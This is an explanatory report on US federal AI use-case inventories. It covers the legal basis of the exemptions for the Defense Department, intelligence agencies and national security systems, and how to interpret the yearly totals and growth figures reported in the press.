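# Why US federal AI use-case inventories leave out military and intelligence uses, and how to read their totals

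## What the AI use-case inventories are and which rules govern them

Most US federal agencies publish a yearly list of the ways they use artificial intelligence, officially called an AI use-case inventory. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for the inventories and combines them. News reports then cite the total as a measure of how much AI the government uses. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports 3,611 use cases across 56 agencies for 2025.

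The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories. The total of 3,611 therefore covers only the uses that agencies bound by the inventory rules listed publicly, and is well below the number of AI uses across the federal government. Readers need to know the current rules to interpret that total, and explanations from 2024 cite rules that no longer apply.

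### What agencies list and who combines the lists

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Each use case is roughly one purpose, so a chatbot that does two quite different jobs can count as two, while a fraud model counts as one however often it runs. Agencies also list uses that they are still developing or buying.

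For the 2025 inventory, OMB gave agencies until December 22, 2025 to file and until January 28, 2026 to post a public version on their websites as a machine-readable table. Each entry includes the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development, any vendor, and whether the agency considers the use high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. For twenty everyday uses of commercial software, such as transcribing meetings or drafting documents, agencies need only file a collective declaration, unless a use is high-impact. Agencies may also withhold a use from the public version if the law or government-wide policy protects it from disclosure, but OMB does not let them withhold one to avoid embarrassment.

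OMB then combines the agencies' inventories into one list. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop, a government technology news site, that OMB was compiling the publicly posted inventories and would release the result on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data. Most headline totals come from this consolidated inventory. Since OMB works from the public versions, a use that an agency withheld should not appear in it.

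FedScoop called the 2024 inventories "civilian". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and left out the Defense Department because it had recently published separate reports on AI there. "Civilian" is more accurate than "federal", but it is still slightly too broad because some civilian departments contain intelligence offices that the law treats separately. The Intelligence Community, as defined in 50 U.S.C. 3003, includes the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and the intelligence offices of several civilian departments, including State, Treasury and Homeland Security. The State Department therefore files an inventory, but its Bureau of Intelligence and Research does not have to contribute to it.

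### The 2020 order and the reason for the exemption

President Trump created the inventories on December 3, 2020, with Executive Order 13960. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2020), sets nine principles for federal AI, including that it be lawful, accurate, secure and understandable. To help apply these principles, Section 5 requires each agency to list its "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI every year and to publish the list as far as law and policy allow. Each agency must also check its existing AI against the order and make a plan to fix or retire whatever falls short.

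Some exclusions apply to organizations and others to systems. Section 8(b) excludes the Defense Department and any agency, or part of an agency, whose functions lie "wholly within the Intelligence Community". Section 9(d) excludes AI in "defense or national security systems", whichever agency runs them. A national security system is an information system that meets the test in 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), and a civilian department can have one.

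The reason stated in Section 1 is that defense and intelligence agencies already had their own AI principles. The Defense Department had adopted its *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020, and in July the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had issued AI ethics principles and an ethics framework for the Intelligence Community. Trump's nine principles were meant to guide the use of AI for "purposes other than national security and defense".

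This is a fair reason not to give the Pentagon a second set of principles, but a weaker reason not to ask it for a list of its AI uses. All three of the 2020 documents are statements of ethics, and the order names no defense or intelligence inventory that could stand in for the public one. Secrecy does not explain the breadth of the exclusion either, since section 5 already limited the inventories to uses that were neither classified nor sensitive. An unclassified Defense Department program for sorting job applications is excluded because the department owns it, regardless of what its entry would have revealed. The most likely explanation is that the inventory was meant for checking AI against the nine principles, so agencies exempt from the principles were exempt from the inventory too. That is an inference from how the order fits together, and its text contains no separate argument for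 the exemption from the inventory.

### The exemption in statute

Two years later, Congress wrote the inventory into law in the *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which was part of that year's defense authorization law and took effect on December 23, 2022. Section 7225 requires the director of OMB to have each agency head prepare an inventory of current and planned AI uses and, within the limits of law and policy, share it with other agencies and publish it. Subsection (d) reads, "Nothing in this section shall apply to the Department of Defense." Section 7228 exempts every element of the Intelligence Community from the whole Act. The Act gives no reason for either exemption.

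The Act's definition of an agency includes independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the order had left out. More importantly, the Act has no exclusion for national security systems. On its face, it requires a civilian department that runs such a system to inventory the AI in it, and national security limits only what the department shares or publishes. OMB nevertheless leaves these systems out of the inventories entirely, based on executive orders and its own memos. The exemptions therefore differ in legal weight. Statute exempts the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, while presidential and OMB policy exempts national security systems elsewhere.

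The statutory duty also expires in about February 2028. OMB had to impose the inventory requirement within 60 days of enactment, by February 21, 2023, "and continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". The US Code notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that carries federal statutes, show the same term. If Congress does not renew the duty and OMB keeps to its winter timetable, the inventory for 2027 will be the last one the Act requires.

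The Defense Department would remain exempt after the lapse, because Executive Order 13960 requires inventories "annually" with no end date and its own exclusions would continue to apply. Without the statutory duty, however, both the inventories and the exemption would rest on executive policy, which a president can rewrite without Congress.

### From Biden's order to the memo now in force

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) set out a much broader AI policy and directed OMB to issue yearly instructions for the inventories. Section 10.1(i) excluded AI used as a component of a national security system from OMB's guidance and reserved that subject for a separate National Security Memorandum. OMB published a draft memo for comment two days after the order.

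Some commenters asked OMB to drop the exemptions for the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community. Others objected to the exemption for national security systems. They feared that an agency could use a trivial national security purpose to shield an AI tool for policing or immigration, and they asked what would happen to systems that serve both national security and ordinary purposes. OMB changed none of the exemptions. Its response to the comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), cited section 10.1(i) for national security systems and added that federal law limits the grounds for putting a system in that category. For the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community, it cited the "express limitations" in the Act. OMB argued only from legal authority and did not contend that a public list of unclassified defense uses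 would do any harm.

Young (2024), then OMB's director, issued the final memo, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required an annual inventory from every agency except the Defense Department and the Intelligence Community. Young still asked the Defense Department for summary figures on the uses the department did not list, so OMB evidently did not read the Act as a ban on all AI reporting by the Pentagon. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) then turned the memo into instructions for that year's inventory. These replaced the earlier instructions under Executive Order 13960 of 2020, though the order itself stayed in force.

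Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 to clear away policies that act as barriers to American AI innovation, according to its opening section as reproduced by CustomsMobile. M-24-10 remained in effect until April 3, when OMB's new director replaced it with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025).

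The exemption stayed the same despite the change of tone. The inventory clause in both memos includes the words "except for the Department of Defense and the Intelligence Community", and both memos leave out national security systems. M-25-21 explains in a footnote that other policy governs those systems, and refers agencies to the Defense Department's responsible AI strategy, its directive on autonomous weapons and the intelligence ethics principles of July 2020. The 2020 order used much the same reasoning.

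M-25-21's safeguards for high-impact AI apply to the Defense Department, except in national security systems. OMB's 2025 guidance requires the department to report when it waives one of these safeguards. Only the Intelligence Community is exempt from this reporting requirement.

| Instrument | Defense Department | Intelligence Community | National security systems | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
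| Executive Order 13960 (December 2020) | Excluded, section 8(b) | Excluded where wholly within it, section 8(b) | Excluded, section 9(d) | Yes |
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | Exempt from the inventory, section 7225(d) | Exempt from the whole Act, section 7228 | No exclusion; limits on sharing and publication only | Yes; inventory duty ends about February 2028 |
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | No rule of its own for the inventory; the Act's exemption applied | Same | Outside OMB's guidance, section 10.1(i) | No; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
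| OMB memo M-24-10 (March 2024) | Exempt from the inventory, but owed summary figures | Exempt | Not covered | No; M-25-21 replaced it |
| OMB memo M-25-21 (April 2025) | Exempt from the inventory | Exempt | Not covered | Yes |

Only Congress can extend section 7225 to the Defense Department, or any part of the Act to the Intelligence Community. OMB may be able to ask the Pentagon for information under some other legal authority, as it did in 2024, but it cannot lift the statutory exemption by memo. To cover national security systems in civilian departments, however, the president and OMB would only have to change their own rules. Accounts that attribute the exemption to Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 describe the rules for the 2024 inventory. They could lead readers to conclude wrongly that the exemption ended when those documents were rescinded in 2025, or that OMB could end it now by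 rewriting a memo.

### The 2026 inventory

No OMB guidance for the 2026 inventory had become public by early December 2026, but unpublished instructions could well exist. OMB circulated its first instructions for the 2025 inventory inside the government in June 2025, and they became public because FedScoop obtained a copy. Those instructions set deadlines of November 4 and December 2. The first fell during a government shutdown, and the final guidance set dates several weeks later. M-25-21 requires an inventory "at least annually" whether or not OMB issues new instructions, but the memo itself may change because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to update its guidance on agencies' use of AI every two years.

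Auditors treat the inventory requirement as still in force. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms with loans and other programs, told the agency in September 2026 to set up a process for collecting all its AI use cases and to update its inventory at least once a year. The agency agreed. It had posted its first inventory only that March, two months late for the 2025 round and more than three years after the Act became law. The Small Business Administration is not exempt, so an agency may be missing from a given year's total simply because it had not filed.

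## How to tell whether a use must be listed

Five questions, answered in order, show whether a use should have a public entry in the 2025 inventory and, if not, which rule excludes it. They are based on OMB's 2025 guidance, the latest that is public.

1. Who uses the AI? If it is the Defense Department or an element of the Intelligence Community, the use stays out and the other questions do not arise.
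2. Is the AI a component of a national security system? If so, it stays out, even at a civilian department.
3. Is the use basic or applied research? If so, it stays out, unless the research is meant to produce a particular application for an agency, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or an approved agreement will move it into operations.
4. Is it one of the twenty everyday commercial uses, such as drafting or transcription? If so, and if it is not high-impact, the agency may declare it collectively instead of giving it an entry.
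5. Does the law or government-wide policy protect it from disclosure? If so, the agency reports it to OMB but may leave it off the public list.

Any other AI use needs a public entry, including AI that is embedded in a larger system or built by a contractor. Under Vought's memo M-25-21, programs that follow only rules written by people do not count as AI, so a script that copies invoices from one database to another does not need to be listed.

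### The legal test for a national security system

The question about national security systems is the hardest to answer from outside. The test is in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Definitions* (2020). It applies to any information system that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs for it. Such a system is a national security system if it meets any one of these conditions:

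- its function, operation or use involves intelligence activities;
- it involves cryptologic activities (making and breaking codes) related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
- it involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions;
- procedures for information classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy protect it at all times.

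The statute makes an exception for routine administrative and business systems, including payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management. An agency therefore cannot claim that ordinary payroll software is a national security system on the grounds that military missions depend on paying soldiers. But the exception limits only the condition about mission-critical systems, so a payroll system for undercover officers that is classified at all times still meets the test.

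OMB excludes AI only "when it is being used" as a component of such a system. A department's inventory can therefore include a commercial model used on its ordinary network but leave out the same model's use on its classified network.

### Three reasons for a missing entry

A use may be missing from the public list because the whole organization is exempt, because one system at a civilian agency is exempt, or because the agency reported the use to OMB but withheld it from the public. These cases have different consequences, but the public list looks the same in all three.

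| Situation | Does OMB receive an inventory entry? | What does the public see? | Do M-25-21's high-impact safeguards apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is the Defense Department | No | Only summaries of waived safeguards | Yes, outside national security systems |
| The user is in the Intelligence Community | No | Nothing | No |
| A civilian agency uses AI in a national security system | No | Nothing | No |
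| A civilian agency withholds a use | Yes | Nothing, or a partial entry | Yes |

An agency may withhold a use only if it has a ground such as an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law on public access to government records. If only some details are sensitive, it must remove those and publish the rest. It may not withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or administrative error, or merely because the public never deals with the tool.

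Outsiders have little way to check whether agencies comply. For the 2024 inventory, OMB required agencies to justify each withheld use and to publish summary figures on them. The 2025 guidance requires neither. Agencies that waive a safeguard for withheld uses must still publish the number of uses affected, but there is no public record of withheld uses without a waiver.

### Four cases

A Veterans Affairs tool that summarizes clinical data for doctors is one example. The department is civilian, hospital records are not ordinarily part of a national security system, and a tool in daily use is not research. The tool resembles one of the twenty everyday uses, summarizing a long report, but M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for diagnosing or treating patients, and high-impact uses need their own entries. An official who thinks the summaries are not high-impact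 must document why. Protecting the privacy of patient records does not justify hiding the tool's existence.

The inventory leaves out an unclassified Army program that predicts when trucks will need repairs, because the Army is part of the Defense Department.

Suppose a Treasury Department office outside the Intelligence Community uses AI to trace the financing of a foreign weapons program, on a system that is classified at all times. That is a national security system, so the inventory omits the use entirely. If the same office ran the tool on an unclassified system that holds sensitive investigative files, it would have to report the use to OMB, though it could probably withhold some or all of the entry from the public.

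An office chatbot that drafts memos and summarizes reports goes into the collective declaration, no matter how many employees use it. If the agency also uses the chatbot to screen job applicants, that is a separate use. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so the agency must list that use individually.

### The FBI's Rekognition entry

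Real entries can be harder to explain. In January 2024, the Justice Department disclosed an FBI project with Amazon Rekognition in an update to its 2023 inventory. Rekognition is commercial software that analyzes images and video and can recognize faces. FedScoop reported that the project was in its "initiation" phase and that neither Amazon nor the department would clarify whether the FBI had access to facial recognition (*Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*). According to Digital Watch, the stated aim was to find content such as nudity, firearms and explosives in images (*Justice Department reveals FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition software for project Tyr*).

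The 2024 inventory has no such entry, although the department listed 241 uses that year. The reason is not publicly known, and each likely explanation has a problem.

The FBI may have dropped the project, but the entry should still have stayed on the list, because OMB's 2024 rules required agencies to keep discontinued uses and mark them as no longer in use. The Department of Justice may instead have withheld the entry. In *AI Inventory*, its page on the 2024 list, the department acknowledges that it held back some information sensitive to law enforcement. But it also describes a preference for partial release, and withholding a project that the press had already covered would be odd.

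The 2024 rules let agencies remove uses that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. The FBI could have reclassified the project as research, or moved it to the intelligence side of the bureau. By law, only the FBI's intelligence elements belong to the Intelligence Community, but the distinction is not always clear in practice. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General treated the FBI as an element of the Intelligence Community in an audit that also found the bureau had inventoried its AI uses. A clerical mistake is also possible.

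Rekognition appears again in the 2025 inventory, but for a different purpose. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Marshals Service is developing or acquiring it to find duplicate prisoner records. That does not show what happened to the FBI's project.

### Safeguards that still reach the Defense Department

A use that is exempt from the inventory may still have to follow other rules on AI. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by an AI-assisted decision must be able to get a human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these safeguards in place. They must stop any high-impact use that does not comply, unless it is a limited pilot or has a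 waiver. Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

These rules apply to the Defense Department, except for its national security systems. For example, the department does not have to list a program that sorts job applications in an inventory, but if hiring depends largely on the program's output, the department must test it and let rejected applicants appeal where appropriate. If the department waived one of these safeguards, the public could learn of the program from the waiver.

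The Army's repair predictor is a less clear case. If it runs on a depot computer that orders truck parts, it looks like routine logistics. If it is built into a tank, it involves equipment that is part of a weapon, so it is a national security system and the safeguards do not apply. Even at the depot, the safeguards apply only if the predictions are a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, such as whether a vehicle is safe to drive.

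M-25-21 also presumes that AI used for attack or active defense is high-impact if it could seriously injure people. But most military AI of that kind would be part of a weapon or of command and control, so the memo would not cover it. The memo's safeguards for high-impact AI therefore probably matter more in the department's hospitals and personnel offices than on the battlefield. They are only a recommendation for the Intelligence Community.

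### The objections of 2023 and OMB's reply

OMB received 208 written submissions on its draft memo in late 2023. Some called for dropping the exemptions. Some raised fears about policing and immigration tools, which they blamed on the breadth of the legal definition. Others asked about systems with both security and ordinary functions, and about systems that civilian and intelligence agencies share. Some wanted OMB to cover all of these explicitly, except when the Intelligence Community itself was the user.

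OMB rejected these requests in March 2024, mainly on the legal grounds described earlier. It also said that designating a national security system is not a step for an agency to take "lightly", and pointed to the strict governance and cybersecurity requirements that come with the designation.

The legal argument still holds for the two exemptions in the Act, but it is now weaker for national security systems because Trump revoked the order that OMB cited.

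The argument about designation is only partly convincing. Extra security work should discourage an agency from relabeling an ordinary database, but a database that already meets the required security standards would need little extra work. More importantly, a system qualifies if its use "involves" intelligence activities, and the statute sets no minimum level of involvement. An immigration database that intelligence analysts also search might qualify, and the exception for routine administration would not exclude it. In its reply, OMB did not name anyone who would check an agency's judgment.

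OMB also did not explain how to treat mixed systems, though the current wording covers some cases. If a civilian agency and an intelligence agency use the same tool, the civilian agency must list its own use unless the tool is part of a national security system. Agencies leave AI in such a system out of the inventory, apparently even when it does ordinary work.

The security exemption has not kept all policing tools off the list, but there are signs of omissions. FedScoop found that the Justice Department listed 315 uses for 2025 and rated 114 of them high-impact. They include facial recognition and a tool that predicts misconduct by new prisoners. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reports that three FBI entries for facial recognition give 2025 as the date of deployment, although the bureau had reportedly used the technology for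 years. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that the department also acknowledged withholding some information in 2025. None of this shows whether the security exemption, withholding or neglect kept earlier uses off the list.

A federal advisory subcommittee on law enforcement had already found these inventories "quite thin". American Police Beat (2024) reports that after the Rekognition disclosure, the subcommittee voted unanimously to change its recommendations on excluded uses, to clarify the exemptions and make the inventories more complete.

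### The case for secrecy and proposals to narrow the exemption

Civil-liberties groups have criticized what the inventories contain. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told FedScoop that the Justice Department's list shows a government "aggressively seeking to test and exploit" AI on ordinary people's data. The Brennan Center for Justice, quoted in New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, objected that OMB's risk categories focus on effects on individuals and play down the wider system in which agencies use the tools. Neither comment is about the security exemption, but Stanley could make his only by reading public entries. The exemption prevents similar criticism of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which have no public entries.

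Some commenters told OMB in 2023 that publishing inventories could help hostile actors. An entry can name the vendor and the system and describe the data behind a model, which would help someone decide which supplier to attack. A full list might also reveal what an agency cannot do. OMB answered that agencies already have procedures for deciding what to release, which may include assessing how an adversary could use it. Security is a good reason to remove details from public entries, and sometimes to withhold whole entries. It is a weaker reason not to compile a list at all, since an agency could send Congress a classified one, although any central list is a target for spies.

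Section 14 of the *PREPARED for AI Act* (2024), a now-defunct Senate bill reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and bills, would have deleted the Defense Department's exemption from the inventory. It would also have ended the 2020 order's exemption for classified and sensitive uses. Agencies would have published the number of uses they left out as sensitive and given congressional committees a full list with a classified annex. The bill would not have changed the separate clause that exempts the Intelligence Community from the whole existing Act.

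The House bill *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) has sections on chief AI officers, coordination between agencies and GAO reports. The inventories do not appear in its section headings, so any change to the exemption would have to be in a section on another subject. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, described in Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026), would prohibit the Defense Department from using AI for certain purposes, but such a ban would not require the department to list its AI uses.

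## How to read the published totals

OMB's total of 3,611 for 2025 is the latest in a short series whose coverage has changed almost every year. The earliest figure comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which audited the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies and found 1,241 current and planned uses. Agencies had made 888 of them public. GAO classed the other 353 as sensitive or undisclosed, including any that the agency had not marked as releasable or not.

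For 2023, FedScoop reports a consolidated list of 710 uses, while Burgan, a reporter at the news site MeriTalk, gives 757 without explaining the figure. GAO's earlier count of 1,241 covered everything that agencies sent to OMB, including 277 research projects that the rules excluded, so the drop does not mean that agencies gave up AI. The 888 public uses are a better comparison for the 2023 list, though they probably include some of that research too.

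OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses on December 17, 2024, but OMB had raised the total on the same page to 2,133 by January 23, 2025. The 2025 total of 3,611 comes from a list that OMB last updated on April 14, 2026, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. For the number of agencies, the table also draws on *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings.

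| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2022 | 1,241 | 20 | Everything sent to OMB, including 353 undisclosed uses | GAO |
| 2023 | 710 | 21 | Public uses | Brookings |
| 2024, first version | 1,757 | 37 | Public uses | OMB |
| 2024, revised | 2,133 | 41 | Public uses | OMB |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 or 56 | Public uses listed individually | Brookings; Government Executive |

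### Why the same total rose by both 70% and 105%

Government Executive compared 3,611 use cases with 1,757, a rise of 105.5%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported a rise of nearly 70%, which fits the 69.3% rise from the revised total of 2,133 to 3,611.

The revised total is the right base for measuring growth. The December version left out the Department of Justice (240 uses), the Department of Transportation (66), the Department of Education (54) and the National Credit Union Administration (16), which account for the whole gap of 376. Justice had 314 uses in the 2025 list. Comparing that list with the December total of 1,757 counts all 314 as new, although the department added only 74. By April 2026 the December total had been out of date for almost fifteen months.

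The revision also raised the number of uses that agencies considered a risk to people's rights or safety from 227 to 351. The Justice Department accounts for all 124 additional uses. The December figures therefore leave out most of federal law enforcement outside the Department of Homeland Security.

The 2025 total could change too. OMB updated the 2024 list on a rolling basis, and it encourages agencies to keep revising their own lists. That may be why the Justice Department's own inventories listed 241 and 315 uses while OMB's listed 240 and 314. A difference of one hardly matters, but any total should be cited with its date.

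The number of agencies is harder to settle. Government Executive reports 56 "submitting agencies" for 2025, while Brookings counts 41 and FedScoop roughly 40. The difference is probably due to agencies that submitted something but listed no individual uses. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, declares everyday commercial tools such as Microsoft's Copilot and reports no other uses. An agency that uses no AI must also notify OMB. Fifteen agencies of these two kinds would explain the difference between 56 and 41, but neither Government Executive nor Brookings explains its count, so this is a guess.

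Brookings counted 41 agencies reporting AI uses in 2025, the same number as in 2024. Nine were reporting uses for the first time, so about as many must have dropped out. If Brookings's count is right, comparing 56 agencies in 2025 with 41 in 2024 exaggerates the spread of AI.

### What the entries represent

The total includes many planned, pilot and retired uses as well as AI in regular operation. OMB has agencies keep retired uses on the list for one more year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 of the 3,611 entries, about half, were deployed or in pilot. FedScoop puts the retired share at roughly 9%, or about 325 entries.

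Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed. Combined with the retired share, this suggests that only about a third of the entries, perhaps 1,100 to 1,350, were in regular operation. Some coverage does not separate entries in use from the rest. Government Executive describes the Department of Health and Human Services' 447 entries as "active", but CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) reports that only about 255 were deployed or in pilot.

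The totals also count each entry once, whether it is a tool for one office or a system that serves millions of people. Brookings learned from interviews with federal employees that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R and Stata as AI uses, occasionally more than once, while others had left them out. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one rated it high-impact. According to Government Executive, 102 entries involve some version of Copilot.

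The total can also miss very widespread use, because a chatbot that an agency puts in its collective declaration adds nothing to the 3,611. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. ExecutiveGov describes the collective category as new in 2025, so agencies may have used it for some tools that they counted individually in 2024, which would make the growth rate too low. Brookings adds that the inventories miss AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative that Trump launched in 2025.

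The total includes planned tools, so it can overstate how much AI civilian agencies are using, even though it omits military AI altogether. These errors do not cancel out, because readers cannot estimate the number of tools at the Pentagon from the number planned at a health agency.

### NASA's jump from 18 to 425

NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use of AI had changed much. NASA had started to include research and development uses that it had not reported before.

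The fiscal 2022 figure supports that account. NASA reported 390 uses that year, the most of any agency in GAO's audit, although GAO found that they included duplicates and research that did not belong in the inventory. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at NASA and the Department of Energy later attributed the fall in their 2024 totals to a clarified definition of research. NASA probably had several hundred AI projects throughout. Its count rose by only 9% from 2022 to 2025, and that comparison is inexact because the 2022 figure includes any uses that NASA did not make public.

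OMB's wording may have contributed to the latest jump. In its 2025 guidance, OMB tells agencies to list research meant to produce a particular application for agency use, a category it did not mention on its 2024 page. Many NASA projects could meet that description even if they are far from deployment.

NASA accounts for 407 of the 1,478 uses added since the revised 2024 total. Without NASA, the count rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Energy's count rose from 79 to 340, and excluding both agencies brings the increase down to about 40%. It is unclear how much of Energy's increase comes from changes in reporting, but its count has shifted before when the definition of research changed, so the 40% figure is a useful check on the headline rate.

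FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventories, whether the overall increase came from better reporting or from new uses. "It's probably both and also NASA," Wirtschafter replied. That seems right, but nobody has published a breakdown of the increase by cause.

### How complete and accurate the lists are

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked up to 220 federal agencies in the first years of the inventory process and found that nearly half had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. Many of the agencies it checked are small.

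Twenty of the 23 agencies in GAO's audit filed inventories. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported no AI uses, and the commission was exempt from the requirement at the time. GAO compared each inventory with the official instructions and tested the data for errors.

Only five of the twenty agencies gave complete information for every use. No stage of development was listed for 346 entries, and another 151 listed a stage that was not a permitted choice, such as "FDA approved" at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Four agencies had duplicate entries, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. GAO found that agencies reported about 200 uses in production, out of a headline total of about 1,200. It recommended that fifteen agencies correct their inventories.

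GAO's 2025 review shows faster growth, but in a narrower group of agencies. GAO chose twelve that had publicly reported uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It left one of them, the Defense Department, out of the inventory counts because the department is exempt from the inventory. At the other eleven, total uses rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282.

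The total of 1,110 matches the sum of those agencies' entries in OMB's revised list, so at least the 2024 count is consistent. The growth in generative AI is probably real, since these tools spread quickly in those years. But GAO picked agencies that had reported such uses, so their growth rate is not a reliable estimate for the whole government. More than half of the 282 uses were still in initial planning, purchase or development.

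Following a particular use from year to year is still difficult. Brookings notes that the inventories are self-reported and that some offices are unsure what to include. OMB's consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 omitted the identifiers needed to connect entries across years. In 2025, agencies including the Departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services and the General Services Administration published no unique identifiers. OMB is partly responsible. Its guidance requires agencies to include an identifier in the data they send to OMB but lets them delete that column from the public version.

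Brookings therefore had to match entries by agency and name. It found more than 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, though this method misses any use that an agency renamed. Of the matched entries that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, they labeled 175 high-impact in 2025 and removed the flag from 32. They also labeled eight entries high-impact that they had not flagged in 2024. The overall share of flagged uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, but this is not evidence that federal AI became safer, because the definition also changed from AI that significantly influences an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for one.

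Even flawed inventories can be useful. In March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) and sixteen other organizations urged the White House to keep them as detailed as they were in 2024. They argued that the public and Congress can use the lists to monitor how agencies use AI and spend money on it, agencies can use them to find successful tools and spot harmful ones, and vendors can use them to learn what the government needs. These uses all depend on the individual entries. The total is of little use to a company looking for customers or a veteran who wants to know what a hospital's software does.

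The administration kept the inventories, but they are less detailed in places. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had dropped information about how it managed risks. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information on safeguards.

The Federation's letter also shows how easily the totals get mixed up. It cites more than 1,700 uses and a 200% increase over the previous year, but the increase from 710 to 1,757 is 147%. A 200% increase matches the revised total of 2,133.

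### Where the misreading starts

OMB's 2024 page listed the exclusions, including Defense Department uses, below the table of totals. Its introduction mentioned only "limited exceptions", a poor description of an exemption for the entire Defense Department. An early version of OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory*, posted before the data were ready, used the same phrase and referred readers to the guidance for details.

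An official post on the 2024 inventory was more misleading. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), then the federal chief information officer, wrote that agencies had "more than doubled their AI use in the last year". The inventory showed that agencies had more than doubled the number of entries they reported, many of which were for tools not yet in use. The post also did not mention the military or intelligence exemptions.

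News coverage was often more careful. A few months before the 2025 total came out, FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* warned that the inventories were not designed to include every federal use and that some changes between years came purely from better reporting. Burgan's article on the 2024 list named the Pentagon exclusion, though only in its last paragraph. Coverage of the 2025 total varied more:

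| Publication | Scope in the headline | Where the defense exemption appears | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedScoop | "Disclosed government AI use" | Third paragraph | Nearly 70% |
| Government Executive | "Agencies report" | Fourth paragraph | 105% |
| Brookings | "Across the federal government" | First footnote | 69% |
| Global Government Forum | "In the US federal government" | Last paragraph on the inventory | 105% |
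| ExecutiveGov | "Federal AI use cases" | Nowhere | "More than doubling" |
| CDO Magazine | "Federal agencies report" | Nowhere | "More than double" |

FedScoop's "disclosed" is the most accurate wording in these headlines. The Brookings footnote is slightly wrong because it says "certain" intelligence agencies are exempt, when the law exempts them all. The Brookings study opens with a photograph whose caption cites press reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the former Venezuelan president. The data the study analyzes would not include such a use.

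The reported growth rate became less accurate as it spread. Government Executive's 105% was calculated correctly, but from an outdated base. ExecutiveGov, crediting the news site Nextgov, repeated that the total had more than doubled but gave the earlier total as 2,133. CDO Magazine then wrote that 3,611 was more than double 2,133, although twice 2,133 is 4,266.

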